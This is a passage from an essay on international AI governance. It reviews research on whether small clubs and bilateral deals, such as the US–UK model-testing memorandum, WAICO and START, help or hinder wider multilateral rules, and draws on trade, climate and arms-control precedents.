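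Climate clubs have done less well. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which the United States started as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions. Punishing outsiders is also risky. When the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for their carbon emissions, the United States, China and India fought the plan. Falkner expects clubs to work best among countries that already want much the same thing. In AI, American chips are the nearest thing to a benefit that a club could reserve for its members, but the United States has not so far asked buyers for model testing in return.

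Falkner's last argument concerns legitimacy. Great powers lose interest in a forum where any small state can block them, and a forum they ignore achieves little. One remedy is to give them a privileged place in the forum in return for special responsibilities. Robyn Eckersley, a political scientist, proposed a climate council of 8 to 23 members, drawn from the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable countries. The council would negotiate proposals and then put them to the full UN membership. Falkner doubts this would win over the great powers, because they mainly want freedom to set their own targets. The same doubt applies to AI, because the United States says it rejects global governance of AI altogether, and a privileged place at the UN would probably not change its position.

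### How a small group can do harm

Patrick (2015), in *The New "New Multilateralism"*, accepts that small groups are quick and flexible, and that they let rivals cooperate on one subject while disagreeing on others. He also thinks they will last. But he worries about how they affect those left out and the institutions they bypass.

Countries outside the group have to live with its decisions but have no say in them. They may lose even if the group's rules are good, because its members can design the benefits for themselves. In a large organisation, weaker countries at least have votes, a permanent staff to turn to and the chance to form coalitions.

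They also lose the chance to trade support on one subject for help on another. In the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, countries with little interest in nuclear weapons agreed to help stop their spread in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Patrick argues that such deals are harder to make when each subject has its own group. A country that wants AI training and could offer support on cybercrime would need both subjects in the same negotiation to make that trade.

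Governments engage in "forum shopping" when they dislike the rules in one body and take an issue to another. When one government gets a better result this way, others learn to do the same. Patrick thought the United States had long assumed it would always be the best at forum shopping. In 2015 it tried to persuade Britain, France, Germany and Italy not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a new Chinese-led development bank, but all four joined. China's new AI organisation, WAICO, also shows that other countries can found institutions.

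The slowest harm from small agreements is that they weaken the pressure for general rules. Once powerful countries have met their needs in a small group, they have less reason to spend money, staff and political effort on a wider forum. The forum then performs worse, which gives them another reason to avoid it. Outsiders would struggle to detect this in AI, because governments rarely announce that they have stopped working toward wider rules.

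Patrick's evidence is mixed. The Financial Action Task Force, a small group founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, later got its standards into the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and into UN Security Council resolutions. The G20 strengthened the IMF and the World Bank during the financial crisis. But a forum of the 17 largest emitters, which many hoped would break the deadlock in the UN climate talks, mostly produced summaries of its discussions.

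Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how a group comes to challenge an established institution:

1. A coalition dislikes what the institution does and cannot change it from within.
2. It has somewhere else to go, either another existing body or a new one it could create.
3. The institution fails to adapt, because it does not believe the threat to leave or because some members veto the change.
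4. The coalition moves its work elsewhere, under rules that conflict with the old ones or substantially change them.

If the institution takes the threat seriously at the third step, it may reform and keep its members, so a credible alternative can improve a wider forum.

Morse and Keohane intend this account for groups of three or more states, not for bilateral moves, so it does little to explain the US–UK agreement. It fits WAICO and Pax Silica better, but neither has reached the fourth step, because neither has published rules that conflict with those of a UN body.

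### Three countries and two deals

An example shows how the same first deal can help or hinder a wider one. Countries A, B and C could share their work on testing AI models. The figures are each country's yearly gain compared with having no deal.

| | A and B only | All three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 17 |

Talks between two countries are quicker, so A and B sign first. C gains a little from their deal even without joining, because safer models from A and B are also on sale in C. A and B would gain 6 rather than 4 from a wider deal, so they invite C. C accepts because joining raises its gain from 1 to 5. The first deal has given A and B some early benefits and led to the wider one.

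A might gain 7 from the two-country deal instead of 4, perhaps because its companies win contracts in B when competitors in C cannot offer the same test certificates. All three countries together still gain more from the wider deal, 17 against 12, but A's gain would fall from 7 to 6 if it admitted C, so it refuses. The two-country deal has blocked the wider one, because without it A would have compared 6 with nothing and signed.

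C could still join by giving A something worth 2, such as a concession on fishing rights. A would then end up with 8 and C with 3, leaving both better off than before. Patrick fears that small groups make this kind of exchange across subjects harder.

A different change to the first table produces free-riding. If C gained 6 instead of 1 from the two-country deal, A and B would still welcome C, but C would do better by staying out and letting them do the work.

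Whether a real agreement resembles the first case or the second depends mostly on whether its members lose anything when others join. Britain lost little when Japan or Singapore learned to run the same model tests, and the network of testing institutes formed within months of the US–UK memorandum. Members of an agreement on access to scarce chips lose more, because each new buyer competes with them while supplies are short, and privileged access is no longer an advantage once everyone has it.

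### What happened to tariffs

Trade economists can test whether small agreements help or hinder wider ones because tariffs can be measured. In a preferential trade agreement, two or more countries lower tariffs for each other and charge everyone else a general rate. If the general rate then falls, economists call the agreement a "building block" for wider free trade. If the agreement keeps the rate from falling, they call it a "stumbling block".

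The first systematic evidence from trade suggested that small agreements hinder wider ones. In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Limão (2006) used detailed tariff data and found that the United States cut its general tariff less on goods that it already imported from partners at a preferential rate. The cuts were agreed in the Uruguay Round, the worldwide negotiation that ended in 1994 with the decision to create the WTO. His review of the research, *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006), reports the same pattern for the EU.

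Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) found the opposite in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* They followed ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001 and compared the tariffs each country charged its partners and outsiders in each industry. When a country lowered a tariff for its partners, it tended to lower the general rate in the same industry afterwards. By their estimate, a country that charged outsiders 15% and gave a partner free access would later cut the general rate by more than 3 percentage points. The effect was larger when the partner was an important supplier. It did not appear in customs unions, whose members share a single outside tariff.

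One likely reason for the difference is what each government wanted from its agreements. *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (2006), also by Limão, sets out a model in which a country offers a partner low tariffs in exchange for something else, such as cooperation on labour standards or patents. If the general tariff is 5% and the partner pays nothing, the partner has an advantage of 5 percentage points over its competitors. Cutting the general tariff to 2% reduces that advantage to 2 points and weakens the threat of taking it away. A government that wants to keep its leverage will therefore resist the general cut. American and European agreements often include such non-trade demands.

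The Latin American countries had more to gain from cutting their outside tariffs, the ones they charge on goods from non-partner countries. When that tariff is high, an importer may switch from a cheap outside supplier to a more expensive one in a partner country because the partner's goods are duty-free. Buyers save little and the government loses the tariff revenue. Lowering the outside tariff reduces that loss. Local manufacturers also have less reason to lobby against the cut if they already face competition from the partner. In a customs union, a member that wants a lower outside tariff has to persuade the others, whose exporters may benefit from the high one.

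The two studies also looked at different decisions. The American tariff cuts were part of a worldwide negotiation, in which a government holds back concessions until others offer something, while the Latin American governments mostly cut tariffs on their own initiative. Both results could therefore be right. Neither study entirely rules out another cause, since a government that wants to open its markets may lower both kinds of tariff. Comparing industries within a country reduces that problem but does not remove it.

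*Preferential trade agreements*, a later case study of US imports, found the stumbling-block effect only for goods that received a full preference. A partial preference apparently gives a government too little leverage to be worth protecting.

### How far trade resembles AI

In AI, the closest parallel to a tariff preference is access to American chips. In both cases a large country gives selected partners access to something valuable in return for cooperation on other matters. If Limão's reasoning carries over, the United States has a motive to oppose general rules that would give every country access on equal terms, because they would make its bilateral offers less valuable. This is an inference from trade that nobody has tested on AI. The United States also has a simpler reason to oppose such rules, since they would help China.

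Joint work on AI safety is more like climate policy than trade policy, because testing and reporting mostly cost companies money and reduce risks for everybody. A tariff cut instead creates winners, mainly exporters, who can lobby for it. Falkner similarly contrasts early trade negotiators, who shared out gains, with climate negotiators, who have had to share out burdens.

The WTO also has a rule that its members must normally charge one another the same tariff, so economists can measure how far a preference departs from it on thousands of products. AI has no such rule and no common unit of measurement. A researcher could compare how governments voted at the UN before and after signing an AI deal with the United States, alongside similar governments that signed nothing. But votes on AI are rare, and the vote on the UN's scientific panel was so lopsided that there is almost no variation to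 explain.

The size of the leading country may also matter. In the mathematical model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), a very large leading state forms a narrow group whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broad group whose members contribute little. AUKUS and WAICO fit this fairly well if the United States counts as the larger leader. Pax Silica doesn't, because the United States leads it but it is broad and requires little of its members.

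### Who takes part, and does fragmentation matter?

Research on AI itself deals mainly with the larger bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare a single AI organisation with many separate ones. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated effort, but it might be slow to adapt and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They expected fragmentation to continue, and warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

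Their argument helps explain why a pair of governments might do useful work while a large forum is still deciding what to do. It doesn't show whether today's pairs have done so, because it predates the first agreement on joint model testing. It also concerns institutions that compete for members and authority. A single memorandum between two testing bodies hardly competes with other institutions, although 45 such memoranda might.

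Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, was more worried about overlap. She argued that so many summits, codes and declarations could produce symbolic gestures instead of enforceable rules, and that each body should find its own niche. Joint testing of unreleased models would fill a niche, unlike another declaration in favour of trustworthy AI. But she was arguing about what governments should do, and did not measure whether the overlap had done any damage.

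The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI. It looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty talks. Seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, about 60% of the UN's members and most of them developing countries, took part in none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the result as a paradox of many frameworks and few participants.

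None of the seven initiatives is bilateral, so the count does not show that agreements between two governments exclude anyone. Bilateral agreements may include countries that the larger groups leave out. Laos, for example, took part in none of the seven but has since agreed to set up a joint AI centre with a region of China. The count also predates WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue, both of which include many countries that had been left out.

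Taking part does not guarantee influence either. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention. Five were from Latin America, and none were from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was finished. This is the position Naím recommended for latecomers, who would be welcome to join on terms that others had set.

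*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School, offers a more hopeful view of fragmentation. The researchers collected 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and 71 from the G20. They used a language model for a first sorting by theme, checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes connected. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes, including skills, work, climate and gender equality, but they often chose different means. On biased algorithms, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wanted data that represented African cultures.

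Turobov and colleagues conclude that rules can work together without being identical. If so, small agreements with different rules need not be a problem. But the themes they identify are broad enough that most governments would endorse them, and two countries can agree that skills matter without accepting each other's safety tests. They present the four groups as working "beneath and beyond superpower rivalry", yet the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20. Because they studied the texts of large regional and economic groups, they could not tell whether any bilateral agreement had caused the similarities they found.

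### Could two countries go first?

Most governments would need strong rules at home to support a strong agreement with one partner, and such rules are scarce. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions that matter to the AI market but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Kenya and Brazil. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to test their models.

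Two of these "middle powers" could promise to recognise each other's tests, but they would have few compulsory tests to recognise. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. They studied domestic rules, so their data cannot show whether a bilateral agreement would speed this up. An agreement might do so if a government needed a new law to keep its promise.

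They also report a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. On that view, a small network whose members already know how to test models and exchange results could matter a great deal later, even if it has little influence now.

An agreement between the United States and China could bind most of the companies that build the leading models. The nearest precedent is the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examine in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Each side could inspect the other's sites and exchange data on its weapons, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. No wider forum has obtained that much access to the American and Russian arsenals.

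However, START still had only two members nearly thirty years after the first treaty took effect in 1994. It was also vulnerable to disputes over other issues. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has inspections, has 193 members. Two rivals may need a treaty of their own, but nothing in the START record suggests that others will join it.

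A treaty between two countries could also fix terms that are hard to change later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI safety treaties, most of which would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The proposed limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. If the United States and China chose one, they might settle an argument that could last for years at a large conference, but they might also choose a limit that suited their own companies and left other countries only the choice to accept or reject it.

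Scholefield and colleagues would instead have an international network of testing institutes oversee a treaty, with the power to halt development that is too dangerous. The present Network has no such power, and China is not a member. Several of the proposals they reviewed would have governments revise the limit regularly, as often as every year in one case. A two-country treaty could require the same and give every later member a vote on revisions, so that newcomers would have some control over rules they did not write.
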